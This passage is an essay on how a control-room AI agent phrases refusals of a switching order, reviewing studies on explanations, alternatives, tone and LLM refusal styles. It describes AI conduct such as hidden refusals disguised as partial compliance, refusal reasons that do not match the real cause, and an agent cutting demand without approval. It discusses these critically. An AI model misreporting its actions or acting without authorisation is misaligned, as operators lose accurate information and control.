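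The company that builds the control-room software therefore has to write this refusal in advance. It could read "Blocked by safety filter. Line B still off. Permit not checked." This gives the only cause available to the software, and the last three words warn the operator not to treat the block as a nuisance. The software should take the state of Line B from the network's own instruments, because a filter can also interrupt an agent halfway through a series of switching steps. It should not use a second AI model to infer why the filter acted, since a plausible guess could lead the operator to work on the wrong problem.

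### A one-clause reason for Line B

When the agent does write its own refusal, it can fit the reason into one short clause:

> Not done. Line B still off: no crew release on record.

This version has 11 words and takes 4.4 seconds to say, 1.2 seconds longer than the one that ended with "Permit open". "Permit open" sounds like a fact about the line. The longer wording, "no crew release on record", makes clear that the agent has only checked a record, which could be out of date.

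The wording that mentions the record would serve the operator with the code on the notepad better than "We need the crew's release", which implies that the crew has not given a release. A designer impressed by the pilots' ratings might still prefer "We need the crew's release", because it is the same length, names the next step, and is closer to the form the pilots rated highly.

### Objections to giving a reason

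One objection is that reasons take time. A reason is quick to state, but the operator also has to think about it and act on it, so it is useful only if there is time for both. An operator with 120 seconds left can make a 60-second call to the crew leader. If only 40 seconds are left, there is no time for that call, and the agent should instead mention something that can still relieve Line A. Even then, the words "Permit open" are worth including for the crew's sake.

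Another objection is that a reason gives the operator something to argue with. This is a real risk if the reason is a rule or a moral judgement, because the operator and the agent can lose time debating how it applies. If the reason is a missing fact, there is less to argue about. The crew leader either has released the permit or has not, and a call will settle that better than more messages to the agent. Some participants in Hanson and colleagues' study thought a fuller explanation would make the person stop insisting, although the researchers did not test this. An operator might also use the reason as grounds for an override, which is a separate problem.

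The most serious objection is that the reason may be false. A language model produces its explanation the same way it produces the rest of its text, and it can give a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the refusal. Two of the experiments on refusals depend on the stated reason being separable from the actual cause. Nahar and colleagues assigned the reasons in their study by design, and they warn readers not to treat them as verified reports of the model's internal state.

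In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026) studied 22 creative writers. They instructed a chatbot to refuse ordinary requests, such as writing a story outline, and to explain that an AI lacked the necessary abilities, that the request was inappropriate, or both. The chatbot could have written an outline and refused because the researchers had told it to, but the writers saw a fluent explanation about missing human experience. The writers' reactions depended on their beliefs about writing, the stage of their work and the role they wanted the AI to play, none of which would help an operator judge whether a reason was true.

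In the control room, a false reason could be worse than none. If the agent cites the permit but is refusing because of another instruction, the operator may spend 60 seconds getting the release, only for the agent to refuse again.

Engineers can reduce this risk by taking the reason from the check that blocked the action. The permit system would return "no release on record", and the software would insert those words into the refusal without using an explanation generated by the model. If no specific check caused the refusal, the message should omit the reason rather than include an invented one.

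They can also test the agent before it goes into service. In a simulator, they would give it the order for Line B with the permit open and note its reason for refusing. They would then enter a valid release and repeat the order, changing nothing else. If the agent now switches the line on, the missing release caused the refusal. If it still refuses, the reason it gave was wrong or incomplete, and an operator who relied on it would have lost half of the available time.

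## The case for offering an alternative

Telling the operator that the permit on Line B is still open explains the refusal but leaves Line A overloaded. If the crew is halfway up a tower, the explanation will not stop Line A from tripping. Cutting demand at Eastfield takes 30 seconds and does not depend on the crew, so offering to do it may be the only part of the refusal that can keep Line A in service.

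Research on chatbots and robots provides some support for offering an alternative, but a control-room agent should never give the reply that chatbot users rated best.

### How chatbot users rated the options

In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared four styles of chatbot refusal: baseline, factual, diverting and opinionated. One of their two studies covered requests beyond the model's technical abilities, and the other, requests its policies restricted. Participants found the baseline style, a brief denial with no reason, significantly more frustrating than the others and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

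Zheng and colleagues adapted three of their strategies from this work and ran a larger study, with 480 people in the US. Each participant put two ready-made questions to each of four chatbots, which produced 3,840 rated replies. The questions were ordinary, such as how to make fire without matches. Participants also received a motive to imagine, either harmless (preparing for a camping trip) or harmful (destroying evidence).

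GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written five replies to each question in advance. One answered the question fully. The direct refusal only declined, and the explained refusal added a reason. Redirection declined openly and offered related information, while partial compliance gave general information without indicating that anything was missing. After each reply, participants answered ten questions on 7-point scales. The table shows how much four of the average ratings differed from those for a full answer.

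| Reply | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Explained refusal | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Partial compliance did less than half as much damage as a direct refusal on all of these measures. The ratings depended most on whether the reply matched what the participant had expected the chatbot to share, and the imagined motive made almost no difference.

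The results are much less encouraging for an open offer of an alternative. Redirection is the closest of the five to the Eastfield message, and participants found it only slightly more helpful than an explained refusal, about as satisfying, and less transparent.

One possible explanation is that the alternatives were weak. Zheng and colleagues' example sentence for redirection offers "some general resources" on a related, safer topic. That changes the subject, whereas cutting demand at Eastfield would solve the operator's original problem another way.

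The participants were also not in a hurry. They took 15 minutes on average for the whole study, or a little under two minutes for each reply and its ten questions, and misreading a reply had no consequences. They were asking for information, and a general answer to "How do vaccines work?" is still useful. An operator may instead ask an AI to take an action, such as closing a switch, that has no general version.

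### Training a model to offer something else

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method based on a similar idea, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). Earlier models had learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer it fully or refuse. This made them sensitive to phrasing. For example, o3 gave a full technical answer to a question about setting off fireworks remotely, but refused when the same question was worded a little more suspiciously.

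The new method judges the reply instead of the request. In the first stage, the model learns from examples to choose between three kinds of reply. It can answer directly, give only high-level guidance that stays within the safety rules, or decline with a brief reason and constructive alternatives. In the second stage, the model practises on safety-related requests, and other models score each reply for safety (*s*) and helpfulness (*h*), both between 0 and 1. The reward is the product of the two:

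r = h × s

A reply can score well on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's underlying goal another way, such as by offering a relevant alternative. The scores below are invented to illustrate this.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with a useful alternative | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Full answer with some borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
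| Full answer with dangerous detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Because the scores are multiplied, a bare refusal gets barely more reward than a dangerous answer. When a full answer would break the rules, the model gets the most reward by helping in another way.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with each approach, and tested them on about 9,000 requests from real ChatGPT traffic. The new method made replies safer when the user's intent was unclear, and about equally safe otherwise. Among safe replies to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4.

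Part of that gain follows from the scale, which gives 1 to a hard refusal and 3 to a concrete alternative that advances the user's goal. Human reviewers did not use this scale, so their separate comparison is more convincing. They found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old model's in 30%, with the rest ties. They also rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the old one. The gap was similar between GPT-5 and o3, although those models differ in many other ways.

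The scale also gives general safety advice a 2, lower than an alternative that gets the user closer to the goal, although both count as redirection. Reminding the operator about overload procedures would score 2, and the Eastfield offer would score 3.

### A robot that fetches a trolley

The chatbot studies concern requests for information, but *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) covers physical orders. Its Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark is a simulator in which a robot has to judge the risk of each command from a human partner. The robot can obey, ask for clarification, propose an alternative or refuse in one of four ways: plainly, with a neutral explanation, with an empathic explanation, or "constructively", with a safer alternative. The paper distinguishes a constructive refusal ("no, but...") from a proposal that never quite refuses ("let's instead...").

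In a study of how people judge a robot's reactions to instructions, 54 people, mostly aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine, read ten scenarios. In one, a supervisor tells a robot to lift a crate that exceeds its rated capacity. For each scenario, each participant saw one of three reactions, chosen at random. The robot either obeyed, refused out of concern that someone could get hurt, or refused and offered another way to do the job, such as moving the crate on a dolly.

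On a 7-point scale, participants' trust in the robot averaged 2.84 when it obeyed, 6.11 when it refused empathically and 6.20 when it refused constructively. They judged the constructive refusals safest and the empathic ones most empathic.

The large difference is between obeying and refusing. The two kinds of refusal are only 0.09 points apart on trust. No participant rated a plain refusal, so the ratings cannot show how much the offer of a dolly added, but they do show that people can welcome a refusal when the danger is obvious. Zheng and colleagues' participants, by contrast, liked full answers best even when they were imagining a harmful motive. An operator who knows that a crew may be on Line B is in a similar position to the people reading about the crate, but one who is sure that the crew left an hour ago may see the Eastfield offer as a distraction.

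Kuzmenko and Shvai also trained simulated robots with and without the options of asking for clarification and proposing an alternative. Without these options, the share of risky commands that the robots obeyed with harmful results rose from 1.7% to 5.0%. The score for how well their refusals matched the truly risky commands fell from 0.81 to 0.46 out of 1. But the researchers removed both options together, so the benefit may have come mainly from asking questions. They also programmed the simulated humans' reactions to these options rather than observing real people.

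Asking can matter in the control room as well. The agent suggests cutting demand at Eastfield because it guesses that the operator wants Line B in order to relieve Line A. That won't help if the operator wants to restore supply to a hospital on Line B. The guess is safe enough to act on when an overload alarm is sounding. Otherwise, it may be better to take three seconds to ask "What is Line B needed for?" than to offer an alternative that solves the wrong problem.

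### The danger of a hidden refusal

The main objection to this approach is that partial compliance, the form that chatbot users rated best, never states a refusal. Zheng and colleagues write that it creates an "illusion of compliance", and their data support this. When participants rated how far the chatbot had complied with their request on a 7-point scale, partial compliance scored only 1.34 points below a full answer, compared with 3.13 points below for redirection, 3.39 for an explained refusal and 4.18 for a direct refusal. The participants had time to read carefully, and the researchers had asked them specifically about compliance, but they still thought the chatbot had done much of what they wanted.

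In the control room, partial compliance might look like this:

> Restoring a parallel line is an effective way to relieve an overload. The usual sequence is to confirm isolation, remove earths and close the breakers in order. The load on the first line should then begin to fall.

This takes 15.6 seconds to say at 150 words a minute. Suppose the operator mistakes it for a progress report and watches Line A for a minute before becoming suspicious. About 76 seconds have now passed. The Eastfield cut takes 30 seconds, which leaves the operator 14 seconds to work out what happened, think of the cut and order it. They may also have told a neighbouring control room that Line B will soon be on, so people there are planning around a line that is still off.

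Zheng and colleagues' participants would probably have rated a bare "Not done. Line B still off" much worse. But the operator would have known that Line B was still off and had nearly two minutes to act on that.

The high ratings for partial compliance may depend on hiding the refusal. Redirection also gives the user something in place of the full answer, but it admits to refusing, and its ratings were close to those of an explained refusal. The two strategies also differed in content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of admitting the refusal. Still, a designer should not assume that partial compliance would keep its advantage if it admitted to refusing.

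Anthropic's constitution for Claude (Askell et al.) rules out hidden refusals. It says that deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate people violate honesty norms, and it counts misleading implication and selective emphasis as deception even if every statement is true. It also says Claude should consider alternatives to outright refusal in borderline cases. A model can meet both demands by refusing openly and offering something else.

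The constitution also covers the company that builds the control-room software, or the "operator" in Anthropic's terms. Askell and colleagues write that Claude should by default be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, whatever that company's instructions, so that they can seek help elsewhere. The person at the desk might turn to a colleague who can cut demand by hand, but will only do so in time if they know that the agent has refused.

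OpenAI's reward counts transparent refusals towards helpfulness, but its formula has no separate term for whether the reader can tell that something is missing, so a vague answer that seems useful could still earn a good score.

### Refusing first and then offering

A supporter of alternatives can answer that the agent should say "not done" before it offers anything. Models can already write replies in this order. In Yuan and colleagues' example, GPT-5 answers the fireworks question by first stating which details it will not provide, then suggesting official standards, manufacturers' data and other kinds of help.

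Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, get a similar result without retraining the model. They adjust its internal activity while it writes, pushing it both towards refusal and towards constructive help. To find the adjustment for constructive help, they compare the model's activity when told to refuse in one bare sentence with its activity when told to add a reason and one safe alternative.

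As the reply gets longer, the push towards refusal weakens and the push towards alternatives strengthens, so the reply tends to open with a refusal and move on to an alternative. If *i* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) written so far and *T* is the maximum length, the push towards refusal is its starting strength times 1 − √(i/T), and the push towards alternatives is its starting strength times 1 + √(i/T). With a limit of 400 tokens, the refusal push would fall to 75% of its starting strength after 25 tokens and 50% after 100, while the other push would rise to 125% and then 150%.

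Kwon and colleagues report that this made two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, reply more constructively to harmful requests while staying useful on harmless ones. One of their measures counts only replies that both refuse and offer an alternative, which would be good for evaluating a control-room agent too.

But a tendency is not enough when lives depend on the opening words. The company that builds the control-room software can have ordinary code display "Not done. Line B still off" whenever the agent declines a switching order, and let the model write only what follows. The refusal would then appear even if the model's text were vague.

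Even when the refusal comes first, the operator can misread the alternative. "Not done. Cutting 40 megawatts at Eastfield" could mean that the agent has started the cut, is about to start it or is suggesting it. The agent can avoid this ambiguity by writing "I can cut" to make an offer and "I have cut" to report an action.

The operator's reply can also be ambiguous. If the refusal mentions both the missing crew release and the Eastfield cut, "OK" might mean "go ahead" or "I'll call the crew". The agent could ask for a specific reply, such as "cut Eastfield", which the operator is unlikely to say by accident.

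### How many alternatives to give

GPT-5's reply about fireworks includes five suggestions and is more than 160 words long. Reading it aloud at 150 words a minute would take over a minute, more than half the time the operator has. Someone planning a display next month has more time and may welcome the choice.

An operator under time pressure has to compare each extra option as well as hear it. "I can cut 40 megawatts of demand at Eastfield" takes 3.6 seconds to say. A second option of the same length brings this to 7.2 seconds, and the operator then has to compare how much load each would relieve, how fast each would work and who would lose power. The agent can make that comparison sooner than the operator can, so it should normally offer only the best option.

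An operator who is given a single suggestion may assume it is the only one, or accept it just because it was offered. A second option is worth the time when the choice depends on something the agent doesn't know, such as whether a clinic at Eastfield has a working backup generator. Otherwise the software can list further options on the screen, where the operator can ignore them.

One bad alternative is worse than none. Kwon and colleagues measure what they call leakage, the share of alternatives that are themselves unsafe, and calculate the rate of safe alternatives as

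safe alternatives = alternatives × (1 − leakage)

If an agent offered an alternative in 90% of its refusals and 10% of those alternatives were unsafe, 81% of its refusals would include a safe alternative and 9% would include a dangerous one. In the control room, a dangerous alternative might overload a different line or re-energise equipment that another crew is repairing. An operator with seconds left would struggle to notice the danger, and may trust the suggestion more because the agent has just been careful about Line B.

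The agent should therefore test its own suggestion the same way it tests the operator's order, including checking whether the operator has authority to approve it. The network company could also work out alternatives for common overloads in advance and let the agent choose from those. If nothing passes the tests, the agent can say "No safe alternative found," which takes 1.6 seconds and lets the operator know to start looking elsewhere.

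### Offering the cut or making it

If an offer takes 10 seconds to say and the operator needs 2 seconds to reply, making the cut without asking would save only 12 seconds. If the cut itself takes 30 seconds, the whole process takes 42 seconds, so an agent that has 120 seconds has time to ask.

Acting without approval would save Line A only if there were less than 42 seconds left but still at least 30. A shorter offer narrows that window further:

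> Not done. Line B still off. Permit open. Approve Eastfield cut?

This has 11 words and takes 4.4 seconds, so the process takes 36.4 seconds with the same 2-second reply. Acting without approval would then matter only in a window of about six seconds. The window would be wider if the operator were distracted or slow to answer, which is fairly likely in an emergency.

But the agent may not know that the clinic's generator is out for repair. The operator may also have already asked a colleague to cut demand somewhere else, in which case twice as many customers as necessary would lose power. Even if the agent's cut turns out well, the operator has to make sense of a change they did not order while still absorbing the refusal. Nobody asked for this cut, and Askell and colleagues say that Claude should avoid actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm even when someone does ask for them.

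The network company could settle the question beforehand by, for example, authorising the agent to cut up to 40 megawatts at Eastfield if Line A is within 35 seconds of tripping and the operator has not answered. The agent would then be carrying out a decision that people had time to consider, taking the clinic into account. Without such authority, it should offer the cut and wait for an answer. If it makes the cut, its message should report this separately from the refusal: "Line B still off. Eastfield: 40 megawatts cut."

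### A refusal for Line B with one alternative

With 120 seconds left and no advance authority, the agent could say:

> I left Line B off because no crew release is on record. I can cut 40 megawatts of demand at Eastfield in 30 seconds if you say "cut Eastfield".

This has 26 words and takes 10.4 seconds. It includes "takes 30 seconds" because the operator has to accept the offer while there is still time for the cut to work.

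With this much time left, the reason can stay before the offer. Putting the offer first would present the next step only 2 seconds sooner, and the operator might start to close the switch from another terminal before reading the reason. If the operator accepts as soon as the message ends, the cut will be complete with more than 75 seconds to spare, which is enough time to also call the crew leader and find out whether Line B can come back on.

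## How polite, blunt or moral a refusal should sound

The refusal for Line B can now state what did not happen, why, and what the agent could do instead, but its tone is still undecided. If colleagues overhear the agent reproach the operator, the operator could lose some standing with them as well as the use of Line B.

A designer could soften every refusal to protect that standing. The designer could also match the tone to how wrong the order is, with a mild reply to a small lapse and a sharp one to a dangerous order, or keep the agent direct and formal whatever the order. The closest tests of these approaches come from one robotics laboratory at the Colorado School of Mines, whose later results partly revised its earlier ones.

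### One refusal in four styles

The case for softening a refusal draws on the linguists Brown and Levinson's theory of positive and negative face. As Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) explain in *Tact in Noncompliance*, the threat to face depends on the difference in power between the two parties, how close they are, and how much the topic or request imposes. A software agent ranks below the operator, is not their friend and is blocking an urgent order, so by this theory it should word its refusal very carefully.

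Linguists group the ways of managing the threat into four strategies, which *What a Thing to Say!* (Mott, Fanganello and Williams, 2024) adapts for robots. "Positive" and "negative" here refer to the two kinds of face, not good and bad. The table applies the strategies to Line B. The wordings are invented, and the speaking times assume 150 words a minute.

| Strategy | How it works | Version for Line B | Seconds |
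|---|---|---|---|
| Bald on record | States the point directly | "Not done. Line B stays off. No crew release on record." | 4.4 |
| Positive politeness | Appeals to the wish for acceptance, with informal and friendly language | "Good thinking, but let's leave Line B off until we hear from our crew." | 5.6 |
| Negative politeness | Respects the wish for autonomy, with formal language, apology and reference to rules | "I am sorry, but Line B must stay off. Switching requires a crew release, and none is on record." | 7.6 |
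| Off record | Hints, and leaves the listener to infer the point | "There still seems to be a permit open on Line B." | 4.4 |

The off-record version takes as long to say as the bald one and, like the first officers' hints to captains, doesn't state the main point. The friendly version has a subtler fault, because "let's leave" sounds like a proposal the operator can turn down.

Misreadings of this kind also happen between people. *The Risk of Polite Misunderstandings*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, concludes that politeness takes mental effort and creates confusion about what the speaker means. This can be useful when little is at stake but dangerous when a crew is flying a plane in an emergency. According to Live Science's *Kind Words Can Lead to Harsh Consequences*, which covers the same review, people become more polite as a subject becomes more sensitive,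 so they are likely to be vaguest when a mistake would do the most harm. A designer who copies human manners into a control room risks copying that habit too.

### Matching the tone to the wrong

Jackson and colleagues argued that a robot's refusal should threaten the face (public self-image) of the person giving the command in proportion to how wrong the command is. An overly harsh refusal breaks the norms of politeness, but a robot that responds too gently to a flagrant wrong may seem to condone it.

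The study tested this with 58 people in the US, recruited online. They watched videos in which Pepper, a humanoid robot, taught two students the game Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether there was money in the absent student's wallet. The robot replied with a question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"). Everyone saw all four combinations of request and reply and rated each on scales from 0 to 100.

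On the harshness scale, 50 meant just right. The question suited the request for a hint, and the rebuke roughly suited the request about the wallet. There was overwhelming evidence that the rebuke was too harsh for the hint (a Bayes factor of about 89,000), but weak evidence that the question was too mild for the wallet (a Bayes factor of 2.7). A Bayes factor measures how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under its rival.

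Of the two mismatched responses, rebuking the student who wanted a hint clearly made people like the robot less, but answering the request about the wallet with a mild question did not. Jackson and colleagues therefore advise designers to err towards less face threat.

That advice suits an agent that cannot tell how serious the operator's lapse was. But the particular mild reply Jackson and colleagues used would be a poor model. If the agent answered the order with "Are you sure Line B should be on?", the operator would probably take it for a routine confirmation and say "yes".

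### Direct and formal replies

Mott and colleagues separated harshness from directness. In their 2024 study, 31 people from the university community played Riley, who was building a circuit with a partner, Sam, and a robot. While Sam was out of the room, Riley asked the robot for one of four things: Sam's code for collecting payment, a falsely improved task time, agreement that Sam was unqualified, or help with a harmless prank.

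The robot gave one of four replies, so each participant went through 16 exchanges.

- The bald reply was "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable."
- The positively polite one began "Hey friend" and ended by asking, "aren't you trying to get us written up today?"
- The negatively polite one apologised and said that it was the robot's duty to remind Riley that "on this team, we don't ask such things".
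- The off-record one was "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say."

Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don't Ask Such Things*, repeated the experiment online with 200 people, most of them in North America. Each person watched four short videos. The table gives average ratings from both studies on scales from 1 to 7, where higher is better.

| Robot's reply | Effective, 31 people | Effective, 200 people | Appropriate, 31 people | Appropriate, 200 people |
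|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 5.32 | 5.17 | 5.11 | 5.76 |
| Positive politeness | 4.12 | 4.63 | 4.62 | 5.24 |
| Negative politeness | 5.00 | 5.13 | 5.85 | 6.14 |
| Off record | 3.65 | 4.05 | 4.62 | 5.14 |

Both groups rated the two direct replies as more likely to be effective than the two indirect ones, and both found the formal apology the most appropriate. But when participants judged how well each reply's harshness fitted the request, they rated the bald reply closest to ideal and the others as more polite than Riley deserved. People can evidently think someone deserves a harsher answer and still prefer a robot to give a courteous one.

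Mott and colleagues derived a policy from the first study that they call bounded proportionality. The robot responds more harshly to more severe wrongs, but only within direct and formal language. It gives the bald reply to wrongs with material consequences, such as tampering with pay, and the formal reply to social wrongs, such as insulting Sam.

The replication supports using only direct language more strongly than it supports varying the harshness. In the first study, people found the bald and formal replies about equally appropriate when Riley asked for the payment code, but preferred the formal reply when Riley belittled Sam (5.68 versus 4.45 for the bald reply). Among the replication's 200 online participants, the preference for direct replies did not clearly depend on what Riley had asked. Mott and colleagues interpret this as a more universal preference for bounded proportionality,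 but it also weakens the reason for switching between the two direct styles. A network company could reasonably use one direct style for every refusal.

Their summary describes indirect wording as "uncanny, irritating", or in conflict with other norms of collaboration. That phrase is based on participants' comments, which are much weaker evidence than the ratings. The comments answered a general question about what else participants would want to know, and only five of the 200 participants mentioned the robot's choice of words. One of them complained that the robot "didn't even give a yes or no", which would be a serious fault in a control room.

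None of the four replies resembles the refusals a control room needs. The bald reply condemned the request as well as refusing it, so the experiments did not test a plain statement of fact such as "Not done. Line B stays off." The friendly reply was deliberately passive-aggressive, and a sincerely warm one might have done better. Pilots rated "we need to" above commands, but they were imagining a colleague, and a robot may not have the standing to speak as one. The word "we" is probably not the problem, since the formal reply used it too.

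The formal reply also combined an apology, an appeal to duty and a general rule, so its high ratings don't show which of these people liked. In speech, "I am sorry" would delay the news about Line B by 1.2 seconds, and an operator might take it as a sign that the system had failed. The impersonal phrase "no crew release on record" serves much of the purpose of negative politeness, because it attributes the refusal to a missing record rather than to anyone's judgement. It adds no time, because the operator needs that fact anyway.

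### Four experiments on etiquette

Human factors researchers have studied the manners of automated systems under the name "automation etiquette". Their results seem to conflict, partly because they have used "etiquette" to mean quite different things.

*Trust and etiquette in high-criticality automated systems* (Parasuraman and Miller, 2004) describes the best-known experiment. Sixteen people, some of them pilots, diagnosed aircraft engine faults in a simulator, using information and advice from an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust* (Guyton, 2021) reports that people performed nearly as well when the aid was well-mannered and 60% reliable as when it was ill-mannered and 80% reliable.

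De Visser, Shaw and colleagues (2009) note in *Could you be a little nicer?* that bad manners in that experiment meant repeated interruptions. So the result has more to do with when a machine speaks than with whether it says "sorry". An agent that repeated the Eastfield offer every five seconds while the operator was on the radio to the crew leader would have bad manners in this sense, however courteous the offer was. It should make the offer once and leave it on the screen.

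De Visser and colleagues varied the tone of voice instead. Fourteen people directed unmanned vehicles in a firefighting simulation with advice from a friendly or a rude assistant. They were more accurate with the rude one. They were also less aware of what was going on when the assistant was friendly and right only 60% of the time. The researchers called these results preliminary.

Guyton's Clemson University thesis analysed data from 204 students who had ten seconds to find the closest pair on a map. Some matched taxis with customers, and others matched friendly with enemy military units. An automated assistant listed possible pairs, and the feedback after each attempt showed either good or bad etiquette. Feedback with good etiquette praised correct answers and apologised when an answer was wrong ("I'm sorry, that's incorrect, you will get the next one"). Feedback with bad etiquette only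 confirmed correct answers and blamed people for wrong ones ("you are wrong, you cost the company the fare").

In the taxi task, students who received the blaming feedback chose correctly 68.9% of the time, compared with 64.3% for the others. The military task, which Guyton had designed to feel more important, showed no such difference. The published version of the research, *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance*, reports that bad etiquette made people rely more on the automation, including by favouring its advice over other evidence (automation bias). This improved performance when the automation was most capable, but also increased people's workload and lowered their self-confidence.

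That combination is worrying when a refusal may be wrong. The operator with the release code on a notepad has to trust the notepad over the agent. Feedback after a taxi trial is very different from a refusal, but if blame weakens people's confidence in the same way here, a scolding agent would discourage operators from correcting a wrong refusal, even when its stated reason gives them what they need to do so.

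*Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* (Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin) provides some support for this. Students at a public university and a military academy took a difficult 30-question quiz, most of them with help from a simulated chatbot that gave false information on nine questions. Those whose chatbot used polite phrases, such as "with respect", were modestly better at detecting the false answers than those whose chatbot had a neutral tone, and were more cautious about accepting the chatbot's answers in general.

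The polite answers were about 8 to 10 words longer on average, which would take 3 to 4 seconds to say. Pak and colleagues compared politeness with neutrality, not with blame, so we can't infer much from their results about how much an agent would gain by just leaving out the reproach, which it could do without taking any more time.

### How language models refuse now

A control-room agent built on a general-purpose language model takes on that model's habits of refusal. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, including versions of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. The models did not comply in 77% of the 3,200 replies. The researchers classified those refusals in layers: the reason the model gave, whether it refused outright, and what it added to soften, sharpen or redirect the refusal.

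The table shows the main figures, with invented examples for Line B. The percentages for the four grounds add up to 100%, but a refusal could have several of the other features at once.

| Feature | Share of refusals | How it might sound in the control room |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical ground | 70% | "It would be wrong to endanger the crew." |
| No ground | 23% | "I can't help with that." |
| Policy ground | 6% | "My instructions don't let me switch lines under permit." |
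| Claimed inability | 1% | "I have no access to that switch." |
| Explicit refusal | 90% | "I won't re-energise Line B." |
| Offer of other help | 55% | "I can help with something else." |
| Other help in the same reply | 39% | A list of ways to relieve an overload |
| Explanation before the refusal | 3% | "I understand that Line A is close to tripping..." |

Some of this would suit a control room, because the models mostly refused openly, seldom explained first, and never hedged. The alternatives they offered are less useful than the percentages suggest, because Li and colleagues counted even a general statement that the model was available for other tasks as an offer.

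OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in only 0% to 4%. Nothing equally friendly has consistently replaced the apologies. Li and colleagues leave open whether the developers intended the change or it was a side effect of other training.

They are more concerned about moral tone. They argue that a refusal on policy grounds attributes the limit to the model's rules, while one on ethical grounds blames the user's request. But their ethical category includes any refusal that cites harm or illegality, so "Switching Line B could injure the crew" would count as ethical even though it accuses nobody. The 70% figure is therefore an upper limit on how often these models moralised in their stated reasons.

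Li and colleagues describe two other features that could subtly add blame to a refusal. One is a "normative suggestion", which presents the alternative as morally better than the request. "The responsible course is to cut demand at Eastfield" implies that the operator was being irresponsible, whereas "I can cut 40 megawatts at Eastfield" only makes the offer. The other is sympathy. When a user asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, one Claude model refused and then recommended a mental health professional if the user was having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues think such concern can come across as a judgement. An operator might likewise hear "You seem to be under a lot of stress" as a comment on whether they are fit for the job.

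Every request in the study was harmful, and many concerned serious crimes, so we cannot tell from the figures how the same models would refuse a mistimed switching order. Li and colleagues also measured only the wording, without asking users how the refusals made them feel or what they did next. They used another model, GPT-5.5, for most of the classification. It agreed with human coders on 99% of a sample for explicit refusals but only 83% for help within the reply. The newest models they tested date from early 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer ones.

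The company should therefore test the tone of the model it plans to use, because models can differ widely. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 apologised in 14% of its refusals and a larger version in 61%. Turning on a model's reasoning mode changed the frequency of these stylistic features by only 2 percentage points on average.

### An honest mistake in a hurry

"Match the tone to the severity" is harder to apply to Line B than to the robot experiments. Severity can mean how much harm the order could do or how much the person is to blame. In the experiments the two mostly went together, because Riley knew that the payment code belonged to Sam. In the control room they can differ widely. Re-energising the line could kill someone, yet the operator who gave the order may have done nothing worse than overlook a permit while watching Line A.

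The operator may not have made that mistake. If the release code is on the notepad, the order was safe and only the record is wrong, so a rebuke for endangering the crew would be false as well as rude. In either case the agent sees an order and an open permit, and the permit system doesn't record what the operator knew or intended.

A moral tone therefore does not fit here. Jackson and colleagues' results also support this, since undeserved harshness made people like the robot less and undeserved mildness did not. Likeability matters less in an emergency than in a board game, but a reproach also invites the operator to defend themselves, and answering "I did check, they called in ten minutes ago" takes about four seconds. Whether a harsh tone also makes people more likely to override a refusal is a separate question.

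An operator needs to know that a repair crew may be on the line, and the agent can report that as a fact. The operator does not need to be told that killing the crew would be wrong, although most participants in Hanson and colleagues' study wanted the robot to say that harming a sleeping person was wrong. A flat "no crew release on record" may sound bureaucratic to an operator about to lose a line, but the agent can mention the crew without moralizing. "Crew may be on Line B" takes 2.4 seconds to say, whereas "It would be wrong to put the crew at risk" takes 4.

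The agent could keep that sentence for a second attempt. One participant in Mott and colleagues' replication thought that a first inappropriate request deserved a politer answer and a repeated one a harsher answer. In the control room, the second refusal can become more serious without becoming personal:

> Not done. Crew may be on Line B. Channel 4 to confirm.

Operators may also worry about who else will read the refusal. About 20 of the 200 participants in the replication asked, unprompted, what data the robot collected or who would see it, and 16 were uneasy about how much power the organisation gave the robot over its workers. A control-room agent's messages will normally go into a log. "Order refused: no crew release on record" is a neutral entry, but "Operator attempted an unsafe action" reads like a disciplinary finding and implies a judgement the agent has no evidence for.

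The hardest case is an operator who replies, "I know they're up there. Close it anyway." The operator is no longer making an honest mistake, and a moral objection would be accurate. The agent can still object only to the act: "No. Line B stays off. It could kill the crew." That is as blunt as anything in Mott and colleagues' experiments, and it takes 4 seconds to say. If the operator also deserves a reprimand, a supervisor can give it after the emergency, once someone has listened to the radio recordings and asked the operator what they meant.

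## What leads people to override or work around a refusal

Suppose the operator reads "Not done. Line B still off: no crew release on record" and then closes the switch from another terminal. The wording may be to blame. But the agent may also have refused six orders that week, five of them only because the paperwork was late. Or the operator may have done it simply because nothing stopped them.

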